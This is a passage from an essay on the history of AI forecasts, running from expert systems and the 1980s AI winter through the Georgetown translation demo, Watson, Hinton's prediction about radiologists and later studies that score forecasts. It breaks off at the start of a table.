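| *The Fifth Generation* (1983): professionals' productivity rises by orders of magnitude | 1990s | Programs that matched specialists at narrow tasks; an analogy with cars | Large gains on some tasks; slow adoption |
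| Strategic Computing Initiative (1983): military systems that combine expert systems, language and vision | Once hardware improved | Existing methods seemed ready | DARPA dropped its vehicle in 1987; speech recognition did better |
| *The Rise of the Expert Company* (1988): firms that automate expertise gain a large advantage | No fixed date | Cases from more than twenty companies | Some systems paid well; Feigenbaum called general adoption slow in 1993 |
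| Ovum (1988): growth of over 30% a year | Well into the 1990s | Working systems at leading banks; cheaper hardware | Sales slumped; rules moved into ordinary software |

### Why companies stopped using them

Gill's study is the best evidence on what became of individual expert systems. Gill used a telephone survey to collect detailed information on an important subset of the commercial applications listed in a 1987 catalogue. By 1992, companies had abandoned most of these systems or let them fall into disuse, while about a third were still thriving.

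The most important factors were managerial. Users did not accept a system, the developers left, the company could not manage the change from development to maintenance, or its priorities shifted. Missed technical or economic targets did not seem to be the main reason.

Probably fewer than a third of all expert-system projects survived, since a project had to make some progress before it could appear in a catalogue. But companies also drop conventional programs within five years, and it is hard to tell how unusual these losses were without a comparison group.

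The technical and managerial causes also overlap. XCON, for instance, needed constant changes by specially trained staff. When the developer of such a system left, the company could not easily replace them, which was a management problem that the technology had made worse. A shift in priorities is easier to treat as purely organisational.

The companies that sold expert-system software mainly sold empty shells, which contained no knowledge of the customer's field. Senator explains that customers wanted that knowledge included, because gathering it was the largest cost. Many buyers also had to hire scarce and expensive specialists to maintain the software, although they had bought it to rely less on specialists.

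Communications of the ACM compares these companies with the makers of relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both technologies came out of research laboratories and reached the market through start-ups with close links to universities, yet the database companies, including Oracle, thrived. So youth and academic origins cannot explain why the shell companies struggled. One likely reason is that both products came empty, and database buyers already had customer and order records to put in, while shell buyers had no existing set of written rules.

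### The collapse of the Lisp machine market

Most AI research used the programming language Lisp, and several companies sold expensive workstations designed to run it. One of them, Symbolics, was the largest company in AI. Its business declined sharply in 1987–88, around the time expert-system software companies were also losing money, so the two declines are easily mistaken for one.

They had different causes. Sun, Apollo and others sold general-purpose workstations to a much larger market, and the specialised machines could not keep up. Expert-system developers could continue their work on cheaper hardware. The Ovum team found that in 1987 sales of single-user software tools costing $3,000 to $10,000 overtook sales of those costing $30,000 to $100,000. An investor in Symbolics could have lost everything even if every expert system had worked perfectly. The collapse is evidence about special-purpose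 computers, but it provides little evidence about whether rules could capture a profession's knowledge.

### The second AI winter and the people who warned of it

An AI winter is a period when funding and commercial interest in AI fall because of disappointing results. Senator counts a first one in the mid-1970s and a second from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s. Communications of the ACM disputes the first, describing the 1970s as a time of steady growth, and puts the length of the slump after expert systems at about two decades. By its account, combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and reached its lowest point around 1999. In South Korea, however, AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

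Several researchers had seen the danger early. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a panel at the main American AI conference of 1984, where Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case for the next five years. The Strategic Computing Initiative would collapse because its vehicles did not work, Japan's government would leave computing, every start-up would fail, large companies would lose interest, and researchers would hurry to rename their projects. He added that he did not think this, or even a milder version of it, was likely.

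By the end of the decade, events had partly matched McDermott's scenario, though according to Communications of the ACM they were unfolding "just as described". DARPA abandoned its vehicle, money dried up, and by 1988 some vendors were avoiding the label "AI". But Japan's project ran for its full term, and the Japanese government followed it with another computing programme. Some of the start-ups also survived well beyond his five years. The Carnegie Group and Inference Corporation lasted until other companies bought them, in 1998 and 1999 respectively. Still, events came much closer to McDermott's scenario than he had thought likely.

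Roger Schank, also at Yale, described how disappointment with AI might reduce research funding. Large companies were forming AI groups from people with little AI training. When those groups produced less than expected, company presidents would complain to senior officials at the Defense Department, and research funding might fall. Schank also distrusted his own forecasts. Ten years earlier he had expected to finish certain work in ten years, and he now thought it might not be possible in fifty. His research was on getting computers to understand stories. Language models now do a good deal of that, so his later estimate may have been too long.

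John McDermott, who had built R1, the most famous expert system, disagreed with the pessimists. He argued that people who found AI less capable than they had hoped would become better informed and would keep paying for it as long as some systems helped them. An audience member asked for successful systems other than R1, which was "fast becoming ancient history". McDermott named a few outside DEC, including the Drilling Advisor, but he did not know how regularly their owners used them or how much money they saved. He could speak more confidently about DEC's own systems. Forecasters outside the field had even less evidence than he did.

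B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University came closest to diagnosing the error. He told the panel that people were looking at a few systems and "extrapolating that all it takes is more of the same", whether that meant 30,000 rules or faster machines. He thought researchers had only weak theories of knowledge and had not worked out which problems their methods could solve. He expected an "AI dusk" instead of a winter. Ron Ohlander of DARPA predicted a shake-out among companies but thought government funding would probably increase.

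The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, made a deeper objection in *Mind over Machine* (1986). They argued that beginners follow rules, while experts recognise situations from long experience and often act without applying any rule. On this view, a program built from an expert's stated rules might be competent but would generally fall short of expertise. MYCIN's results count against a strict version of the claim, because in one narrow task its prescriptions were about as good as the specialists'. The argument was more convincing for work that specialists could do but not explain, which is where knowledge engineers had most difficulty. In the popular press, *COMPUTE!* magazine reported similar fears of serious trouble if people used expert systems before properly understanding how experts make decisions.

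### The case that expert systems survived

Some evidence suggests that expert systems did much better than accounts of an AI winter imply. An exhibit at The Computer Museum (1985) put the number already in industrial use at several hundred, for work as varied as canning soup and planning space missions. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 in use, and 97% of the papers dated from 1986 or later, so publication continued after the vendors' worst years. But companies publish papers about their successes and seldom report switching a system off, so the 440 may include many that did not last.

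*The use of expert systems in business transformation*, a survey of British organisations, reports very little use of the available technology, often in routine roles. This finding is compatible with the more favourable ones, because a few hundred systems across the world's businesses could produce a sizeable literature while most firms had no expert system.

The stronger argument that expert systems survived is that their methods became part of other software, which a count of companies or products called expert systems would leave out. Senator notes that rule processing became a feature of databases from Oracle and other companies. In the 1990s programmers used the same basic idea under the name "business logic", and rules also became central to network security.

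Expert-system technology survived and still has uses, such as database rules that flag suspicious payments. But Feigenbaum and McCorduck had predicted a much larger effect, that professionals would become many times more productive.

### How far the comparison with language models holds

Senator compares the expert-systems boom with the current AI boom in a paper whose latest figures are from 2024 and 2025. He sees the same excitement among researchers and investors in both, and the same need to fit new tools into larger systems. In the 1980s, for example, several airline employees might handle a single reservation over several days. Their work centered on the database that held the reservation, so an AI program that couldn't connect to it was of little use. Companies running AI pilots now face similar trouble, and Senator cites an estimate from MIT's NANDA project that 95% of generative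 AI pilots fail.

Expert systems covered only a small share of a job, and this is the comparison that matters most for other professions. MYCIN did only part of a doctor's work, and a language model that reviews contracts well may likewise leave a lawyer's negotiations and client meetings untouched. Whether the outcome will be similar depends on how much of the job the newer systems can take on.

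Knowledge engineers wrote an expert system's rules by hand, while a language model learns from an enormous body of text. Nobody has to interview a lawyer for months before the model can draft a contract, so the cost that ruined the market for shells has largely gone. Learning from text also partly answers the Dreyfus brothers, because a model can learn patterns from examples even when no expert has ever stated those patterns as rules.

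But a model that learns from text learns only what people have written down. DEC's factory managers knew that customers might want leftover parts as spares, but R1's builders learned this only from a complaint. A language model without such local knowledge could make the same mistake. Senator also notes that what a model learns may be inaccurate and that people can hardly examine it, whereas an engineer could trace an expert system's error to a particular rule. Learning from text therefore weakens the analogy with expert systems a good deal when the question is how much it takes to enter a new field, but much less when the question is whether a firm can trust the answers.

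The same language model can also already write software, draft a legal memo and summarise a patient's record, so success in coding and success in law may now have a common cause. Builders had to supply each expert system's knowledge separately, even when systems shared an inference engine. R1's rules for configuring computers were no use in MYCIN, which dealt with infections, so anyone who extrapolated from R1 to medicine was relying on other builders to repeat the whole effort.

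The range of tasks a general model can help with is the most important difference from the systems of the 1980s, which covered only a small share of a job. If a general model makes tasks that fill 60% of a professional's time ten times faster, output per hour rises by a factor of about 2.2, compared with 1.11 in the earlier example. These figures are invented, and a model that can do many tasks may not do them all equally well. If it were excellent at code and mediocre at contracts, an employer would learn little from its range about whether to rely on it.

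The third difference is scale. Senator writes that estimates put investment in expert systems at around $1 billion in 1985, while corporate investment in AI exceeded $252 billion in 2024. Prices roughly tripled between those years, so the real increase is more than eightyfold. He also cites a figure of 78% for the share of organisations that use AI in at least one function.

Wide use is stronger evidence than investment. It exposes a system to far more cases than MYCIN's ten meningitis patients, and a supplier with many customers can spread the cost of upkeep, which DEC had to bear alone. However, an organisation counts towards the 78% even if it uses AI for one minor purpose. Investment measures what people expect, and investors in the 1980s were also confident.

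Senator describes three ways a boom can end. People may become disillusioned, as they did with expert systems. Expectations may settle slowly as users learn what the technology can do, which he thinks and hopes is by far the most likely outcome. Or the technology may justify the excitement, as the internet eventually did after the hype of the late 1990s. Investors put large sums into the internet before anyone could tell how that boom would end.

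## Other narrow successes and the claims built on them

AI programs before and after expert systems also inspired forecasts far beyond what they had done. In 1954 a computer translated some Russian sentences, and people expected working translation systems within five years. Early programs that proved theorems, IBM's quiz-show winner Watson and software that sorted photographs led to other forecasts. Each forecast relied on an assumption connecting the demonstration to the larger claim, and few people had tested that assumption.

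### The translation demonstration of 1954

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian entered Russian sentences into a computer, which printed them in English. IBM had worked on the program with Georgetown University, where Leon Dostert ran the language institute. Dostert forecast that computers might be translating several languages in important fields in "five, perhaps three, years".

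According to Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, the program had a vocabulary of 250 word stems and endings and six grammar rules. Most of its sixty or so sentences were short statements about organic chemistry that reused a few patterns, such as one substance being made from another. Numerical tags on the dictionary entries triggered the rules. For example, Russian reverses the two words of "major general", so a tag on one made the program look back for a matching tag on the other and swap the two if it found one. The stem *ugl-* can mean coal or angle, and the program used the ending to choose between them.

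Dostert was open about how small the experiment was. He compared it to the Wright brothers' first flight and said that nobody could yet put in a Russian book and get out an English one. But he underestimated how much work remained. He thought 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, a vocabulary 80 times as large as the demonstration's with only about 17 times as many rules. He couldn't test that ratio with the demonstration, because his own team had chosen the sentences. In an ordinary article, far more words have several meanings, and the ending often doesn't settle which one is right.

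Ten years later the US agencies that paid for translation research asked a committee, known as ALPAC, for an independent review. The committee found that no machine had yet translated general scientific text without human help and saw no immediate prospect of it. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) describes how Georgetown's own project tried to produce useful translations in 1962, after eight years of work, and needed people to correct the output. Machine translation with these corrections took slightly longer than ordinary human translation and cost more.

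The committee printed samples of one article on space biology as translated by four systems. Two gave "onion/bow" in a list of plants, because the Russian word means both, and others left many words in Russian. The sentences from 1954 were easier to read than any of these samples, and the committee called such early results "deceptively encouraging".

The newer output was of some use. In a test with physics texts, readers of uncorrected machine translations were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. The committee found more human translators than jobs, but acknowledged that it might have felt differently if there had been a pressing need.

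Computers were already useful for a smaller task. A German military translation agency gave translators a printed list of the technical terms in each text, with their German equivalents. Translators with the lists made a third fewer errors than those with ordinary dictionaries, who took 66% longer on average. Only four translators took part, but looking up terms was a plausible task for a computer to take over.

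By the time Nelson (1967) reported on the review in *Science*, only a few American institutions still had machine translation projects. ALPAC's chairman, John Pierce, had asked for $2.5 million to $3 million a year for basic research using computers to study language. He wanted the research done on a large scale because experiments with miniature models of language had "proved seriously deceptive in the past".

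### Newell and Simon's ten years

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, had better grounds for optimism than Dostert because they had a theory of why their program worked. Simon presented the theory to a meeting of operations researchers in November 1957, and he and Newell published the text in 1958 as *Heuristic Problem Solving*. They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs.

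Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the evidence Herbert Simon and Allen Newell offered. With J. C. Shaw, they had written a program that proved mathematical theorems. Other researchers' programs could distinguish two printed characters, play a fair game of checkers or design small electric motors to a customer's specifications. Simon warned his audience that successful examples were "still very few".

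The theory concerned heuristics, rules of thumb for choosing which possibilities to try when there are too many to check. Simon and Newell distinguished well-structured problems, which have a numerical goal and a known way to solve them, from ill-structured ones such as drafting a company's sick-leave policy. They thought people solved ill-structured problems with heuristics and computers could now do the same. But a theorem prover works with exact rules and can check whether a proof is complete. Nobody can check a sick-leave policy that way, so success with theorems was weak evidence about most of what executives do.

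The mathematician Richard Bellman (1958) objected at once in *On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell*, offering ironic advice to anyone who wanted honour as a prophet: "Never make negative predictions." Simon and Newell (1958), in *Reply*, took him to mean that their forecasts were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist.

Bellman was right about the timing. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after the deadline. AI systems took even longer to prove important new theorems. The prediction about music is hard to score because the result depends on which critics one asks. Most psychologists never started writing their theories as programs.

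Simon made an even larger claim a few years later, that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) dates the claim to 1960, while others cite his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation*. The prediction was badly wrong whether the deadline was 1980 or 1985.

Yet Simon did not expect mass unemployment, because he distinguished what machines could do from what employers would use them for. Langlois (2002) describes his argument, from a 1960 essay, in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*. If an hour of computer time can replace a thousand hours of bookkeeping or a hundred hours of dictation, a firm with limited computer time will use it for bookkeeping first. The share of its employees who are stenographers may then rise, even though computers are faster at dictation than stenographers are.

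The argument depends on computer time being scarce. If computer time becomes cheap enough, the firm can automate both jobs, and in any case the argument does not establish what the remaining work will pay. In a letter to The New York Review of Books in 1966, Simon defended his view by pointing out that US unemployment was below 4% and falling after half a century of rapid technological change. His forecast about employment has held up better than his forecast about ability, but the employment forecast has not been fully tested, since machines have never been able to do everything he expected of them.

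### Watson from the quiz show to cancer care

In February 2011, IBM's Watson beat two of the most successful champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The program searched a large store of text for possible answers, scored the evidence for each and pressed the buzzer when its confidence was high enough. A top IBM executive said that Watson could read all the world's health-care texts in seconds. Mitchell quotes this remark as an example of misleading language about machines. IBM was soon working with two leading cancer hospitals, Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and MD Anderson in Houston.

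Watson's quiz victory was good evidence that it could find facts in text, but finding facts is only part of choosing a cancer treatment. A quiz clue has a short answer that somebody has already written down, and the host can check responses against it. The facts of a cancer case are scattered through test results and doctors' notes, and specialists may disagree about treatment. Even when a patient does badly, nobody can see how another drug would have worked.

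MD Anderson's project ended without treating patients. In a report that became public in 2017, University of Texas System auditors put the spending at more than $62 million. They also found that the Watson tool did not work with the hospital's new patient records system. The auditors examined contracts and payments and stated that they did not judge the science, so their report is better evidence of poor management than of poor medical advice.

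IBM developed Watson for Oncology with Memorial Sloan Kettering and sold it to hospitals in several countries. In July 2018 Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz of the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations. According to the documents, the developers had trained the product on a small number of invented patients instead of real cases. The program therefore learned the preferences of a few New York specialists, much as an expert system would have.

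Published studies mostly measured how often Watson agreed with local doctors. S. P. Somashekhar and colleagues reported in *Annals of Oncology* in 2018 that it agreed with a panel of specialists in Bangalore in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases. They counted a match if the panel's choice was among the treatments that Watson recommended or listed for consideration. At a South Korean hospital, the rate of agreement for colon cancer was only 49%. Some of the difference may reflect local practice and what insurance covers. Neither figure measures whether patients did better, and a program that always agreed with the specialists would have been of little use to them except as a check.

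In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its Watson health business to an investment firm, Francisco Partners.

### The forecast about radiologists

The forecast about radiologists began with a more substantial success. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, a student of the neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton, entered a program called AlexNet in a competition to sort images into 1,000 categories. Its error rate was 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*. A year later almost every competitor used neural networks, and by 2017 many had error rates of about 5%.

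At a conference in Toronto in the autumn of 2016, Hinton said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it obvious that deep learning, the method behind AlexNet, would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. The ten-year deadline passed in the autumn of 2026.

Radiologists are still in demand. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in September 2025 that American training programmes had offered a record 1,208 radiology places that year, 4% more than in 2024. Average pay was $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by more than a third over the same decade, so the real increase was about a tenth. Steve Lohr reported in *The New York Times* in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, which uses more than 250 AI models in radiology, had over 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016.

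AI use has also grown. In a 2024 survey by the European Society of Radiology, 48% of respondents used AI in their work, up from 20% in 2018. American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology by the time Mousa wrote. Many detect a single condition, such as a stroke or a lung nodule, so a hospital would need dozens to cover what one radiologist looks for. Some also perform worse on scans from hospitals that were not in their training data.

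Radiologists also do more than read scans. Mousa cites a study in which reading took up 36% of their time, and the rest went to tasks such as advising other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. If software read every scan instantly and perfectly, each radiologist could do about 56% more work, by the formula used earlier for expert systems (1 / (1 − 0.36) ≈ 1.56). A gain that large could cut the number of jobs if the amount of work stayed the same, but doctors have been ordering more scans.

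Hinton told the Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction. This is a fair defence of his claim about what software could do, but it doesn't justify his advice on training, which assumed that better software would soon make radiologists unnecessary. American radiologists train for at least five years after medical school, so if programmes had followed his advice in 2016, hospitals would have started running short of radiologists in about 2021.

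### The first-step fallacy

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called the mistake he saw in forecasts of this kind the first-step fallacy, a term later taken up by Hubert Dreyfus, the critic of expert systems. Bar-Hillel argued that getting a computer to do something a little is a much smaller step than getting it from there to doing it well. Dreyfus questioned whether the first step went in the right direction at all. His brother Stuart said the early claims for AI were like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

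Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, made this the first of four fallacies that she thought led to overconfidence about AI. Her examples include IBM, which called Watson "a first step into cognitive systems". Written out, the reasoning she criticises goes roughly like this:

1. A machine does something impressive in a narrow area.
2. Narrow abilities and general intelligence lie on a single scale.
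3. The machine's success has therefore moved AI further along that scale.
4. The remaining distance is more of the same, with no obstacle of a different kind.
5. General intelligence is therefore much closer than it was.

Mitchell rejects the second claim, and Bar-Hillel's objection applies to the fourth. Mitchell and Dreyfus both thought forecasters kept overlooking the obstacle of common sense, the everyday knowledge that people use without noticing. The translation programs of the 1960s lacked this knowledge. A person who reads "onion/bow" in a translated list of plants knows immediately that "onion" is right.

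This is a fallacy only in the sense that the conclusion does not follow from the demonstration alone. The conclusion may still be true, and someone with separate evidence for the second and fourth claims can reasonably argue for it. Extrapolating from coding also requires weaker assumptions than this argument does. Someone who expects AI to do legal research soon because it can write software must assume that the two tasks depend on similar abilities, but not that all intelligence lies on one scale.

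Mitchell's own examples show the risk of applying the label too freely. Her list of premature claims includes the claim that GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was a "step toward general intelligence". GPT-3's successors use the same basic method with more computing power and further training, so GPT-3 was a step towards systems that can do a much wider range of work, whether or not those systems count as generally intelligent.

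There was some evidence for this at the time, apart from GPT-3's impressive prose. Jared Kaplan and colleagues had shown in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that language models got predictably better at predicting text as researchers increased model size, training data and computing power. Dostert had no such measurements, only one demonstration with 250 words and a guess about what 20,000 would take. Even so, nobody could tell directly from better text prediction which professional tasks a larger model would be able to do.

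### First steps that led further

Machine translation eventually worked. Web browsers now translate between dozens of languages, and many people use them to read foreign news. Victor Yngve, a translation researcher at MIT, had told ALPAC that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical, but that it was "anybody's guess" how soon researchers would have the necessary knowledge. His forecast proved better than Dostert's or the sceptics'.

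Bar-Hillel (1959), one of those sceptics, argued in *A Demonstration of the Non-Feasibility of Fully-Automatic High-Quality Machine Translation* that the goal was out of reach. His best-known example was a child who finds his toy box in a pen. A reader knows that the pen must be a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen, and Bar-Hillel thought it absurd to expect a machine to have all such knowledge. He was right that translation needs it, but current language models pick up knowledge of this kind from text and can use it.

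The translation systems that succeeded several decades later use a different method from Georgetown's 1954 system. They learn from huge collections of text, including human translations, while Georgetown's linguists wrote rules by hand. Work on the early systems taught researchers a good deal about language, as ALPAC acknowledged, but the 1954 demonstration was a first step mainly because it showed that the goal was worth pursuing.

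Image recognition had more direct effects on later work. In the late 1980s Yann LeCun began using neural networks at AT&T Bell Laboratories to read printed and handwritten characters, and American banks soon adopted the technique to process cheques. AlexNet used the same general approach with many more layers and much faster chips. Within a few years, researchers had successfully applied the approach to other image tasks, including the analysis of medical scans. Hinton was therefore right that the method would carry over from photographs to X-rays, though he was wrong about its effect on radiologists.

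The most striking case is the move from games to proteins at DeepMind, a London laboratory. In March 2016 its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Four years later its program AlphaFold 2 predicted the three-dimensional shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them. Biologists had worked on predicting protein shapes for half a century. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, two of AlphaFold 2's developers, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

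AlphaGo could not have predicted a protein's shape. It chose moves by searching through possible continuations and improved by playing against itself, whereas AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had already worked out. DeepMind carried over its computing resources and a team experienced in applying deep neural networks to hard problems, but it had to develop a new design for proteins.

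Protein prediction also had an unusually good test. Every two years, the organisers of a contest called CASP gave competitors the amino acid sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories had recently measured but not yet published. DeepMind could then check how far its predictions were from the measured shapes, which IBM could not do with its cancer treatment recommendations. A method that learns from measured errors is more likely to spread to fields where errors can be measured, which is another reason AlphaGo's success was a better guide to protein prediction than Watson's was to cancer care.

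### Why a list of failures gives no failure rate

The four forecasts above are discouraging, but people remember them because they failed in an interesting way. People don't retell the story of a cheque-reading program that more banks went on to use. Once a technique works, it becomes part of ordinary software, as the rules from expert systems did.

This selection can distort the record badly. Suppose that 100 narrow successes lead to forecasts of wider use, and that 30 of these forecasts fail. If writers later remember 60% of the failures and 10% of the successes, their list contains 18 failures and 7 successes. A reader would conclude that such forecasts fail 72% of the time, when the true rate is 30%. In general, if a share *f* of all forecasts fail, and writers remember failures with probability *a* and successes with probability *b*, the share of failures on the list is

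*fa* / (*fa* + (1 − *f*)*b*).

The failure rate in the list matches the true rate only if writers remember failures and successes equally often, or if every forecast had the same outcome. The probabilities in this example are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. A list could also make failure look rarer than it is if it came from the brochures of a company that sells AI, because the company will publicise its successes.

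Sceptics' mistaken forecasts are also easy to overlook. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked Dreyfus for arguing that a computer-controlled mechanical arm could not reasonably be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. Papert was hostile to Dreyfus, so his account may be unfair, but the objection has not held up. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind reported that their robot had won 13 of 29 table tennis matches against people of varying skill.

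Whether a forecast looks right also depends on when someone judges it. Macklovitch (1996), in *The Future of MT is Now and Bar-Hillel was (almost entirely) Right*, could still defend Bar-Hillel's predictions about translation more than thirty years after he made them. Another thirty years later, Bar-Hillel's claim that the goal was out of reach looks wrong. Dostert's forecast had failed by 1966 and still counts as a failure because he gave a date. If he had said only that computers would one day translate scientific Russian, the same demonstration would now be listed as a success.

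Case histories are better for learning how an inference can go wrong than for learning how often it does. The Georgetown sentences show that a team that tests a system on examples it picked itself learns little about how the system will handle anyone else's. Radiology shows that software can get much better at reading images while hospitals hire more people to read them. To estimate how often such forecasts fail, a researcher would have to collect them before knowing the outcomes, or at least by a rule that ignores the outcomes, and then score every one.

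## Studies that score forecasts about AI

Early studies of large sets of AI forecasts mostly collected guesses about when machines would match people at everything. Later studies scored predictions about particular tests. Few forecasts in either group concern law, finance or medicine, so the record is less useful for judging extrapolation from coding than its size suggests.

### Predictions of human-level AI

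*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) compares 95 predicted dates for a machine with roughly human abilities. The dates come from a set of 257 predictions about AI, which researchers at the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with advanced AI, found by searching the literature since 1950.

Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, so a range of 2030 to 2050, for example, became 2040. The resulting dates varied widely, and forecasters commonly differed by fifty years. They most often put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. That range accounted for 34% of the 62 predictions that the paper attributed to experts and 39% of the 33 it attributed to non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts showed no sign of knowing more than anyone else. They also tested a popular joke that forecasters expect AI just in time to save their own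 lives, and found little support for it.

Their conclusion about experts was based on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the data did not record who was an expert. The two men had apparently misread a column that recorded how each forecaster had arrived at a date, and they agreed that this was what had happened. Five people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, had ended up in both groups. Armstrong then divided the forecasters by occupation:

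| Group | AI 10–25 years away | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

Armstrong called these data "incredibly sparse", but the differences are large. People who had chosen to work on general AI expected it soonest. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* suggests that published forecasts may lean toward early dates because optimists are more likely to become experts and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published.

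Neither analysis measured accuracy. No machine had human-level abilities in 2012, so all 15 predictions that had come due by then had failed. A collection like this could not include a forecast that had proved correct or had given too late a date, so its failures cannot be used to estimate how often such forecasts fail.

Armstrong and Sotala also argued, independently of the spreadsheet, that experts judge well when they quickly learn whether they were right, and that people who forecast human-level AI get no such feedback. They thought people could predict steady effort fairly well but not new ideas. For example, they doubted that anyone could estimate when mathematicians would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, though they took its age as a hint that a proof was not close.

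In a later paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh studied five cases in detail, including Dreyfus's criticism of AI and a book of Kurzweil's predictions. They found experts generally overconfident and thought explicit models more reliable than expert judgement. But they chose the cases for their fame, so these cases are no better for estimating a failure rate than those in the previous section.

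### How common was extreme optimism?

Muehlhauser (2016), then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, checked the belief that AI researchers have always promised too much against the original texts. He thought the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973 and that later writers had exaggerated even that. A much-cited 1970 article in *Life* quotes Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and the reporter also got Alan Turing's first name wrong.

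A 1972 survey supports Muehlhauser. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 42% expected human-level AI to take more than 50 years, the only answer not yet proved wrong. Another 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 27% within 20 years.

Muehlhauser also found that the Singularity Institute's collection was unrepresentative. About 70% of its individual forecasts came from the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists in the 1990s, or one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. Researchers who expected slow progress may not have published any dates.

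His finding about the 1980s is the most relevant to other professions. He thought the excitement of those years was about expert systems that would pay for themselves, and he knew of only three published individual predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, all extrapolated from computing power. Feigenbaum's forecast about professionals' productivity was therefore a different kind of claim from those Armstrong and Sotala analysed. Shumer's forecast about lawyers and accountants is closer to Feigenbaum's, and nobody has made a comparable database of forecasts like these.

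### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys can collect forecasts from people who might not publish one. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a 2016 survey answered by 352 researchers who had presented papers at two leading machine-learning conferences. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined estimate was a 50% chance within 45 years. Others answered the same question about every occupation rather than every task, and their combined estimate was a 50% chance within 122 years.

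The two answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation. Licensing rules and customers' preferences should not explain the difference, because both questions were about what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt. Perhaps the word "occupation" makes people picture a surgeon at work, including the small duties that a list of tasks leaves out.

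The gap persisted in a much larger survey that Grace and colleagues ran in 2023, with 2,778 respondents. The even-chance dates were 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations, compared with 2060 and 2164 a year earlier. The answers differed by 69 years because of a change in wording, and they moved by 13 and 48 years in twelve months, so they are a poor basis for planning a career. But they do suggest that many AI researchers find it harder to imagine machines taking over whole jobs than individual tasks.

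Some of the surveys' nearer-term forecasts can now be scored. Levermore (2023) judged that since 2016 AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in robotics and playing games. He saw slight evidence that they had correctly ranked the areas by speed of progress. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), respondents to the 2022 survey thought AI was years away from writing a high school history essay, but ChatGPT came out a few months later.

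A newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), covers something closer to Shumer's forecast. It defines general AI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of that person's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. In spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Together these figures imply roughly a one in five chance by 2039, long after Shumer's one to five years. But AI could transform law or accounting well before it meets this definition, which covers every mainly non-physical occupation.

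### Forecasts that were too slow

Forecasts of AI test scores can be checked within a few years, and most of the early ones were too low. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who teaches machine learning at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for MATH, a benchmark of competition problems for school students. The forecasters expected the best model to score about 13% by June 2022, but it scored 50%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, they expected 57%, and the best model scored 67.5%.

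Forecasts in a follow-up contest for 2023 were again too low, but accounts differ on who did worst. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests, did worst, while Steinhardt's own predictions were among the best. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that experts missed by more than the forecasters did. It is therefore unclear from the contests how much knowing the field helped.

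A tournament in 2022 found clearer differences. It brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists, and by 2025 the organisers could score 38 of its 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what then happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
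|---|---|---|
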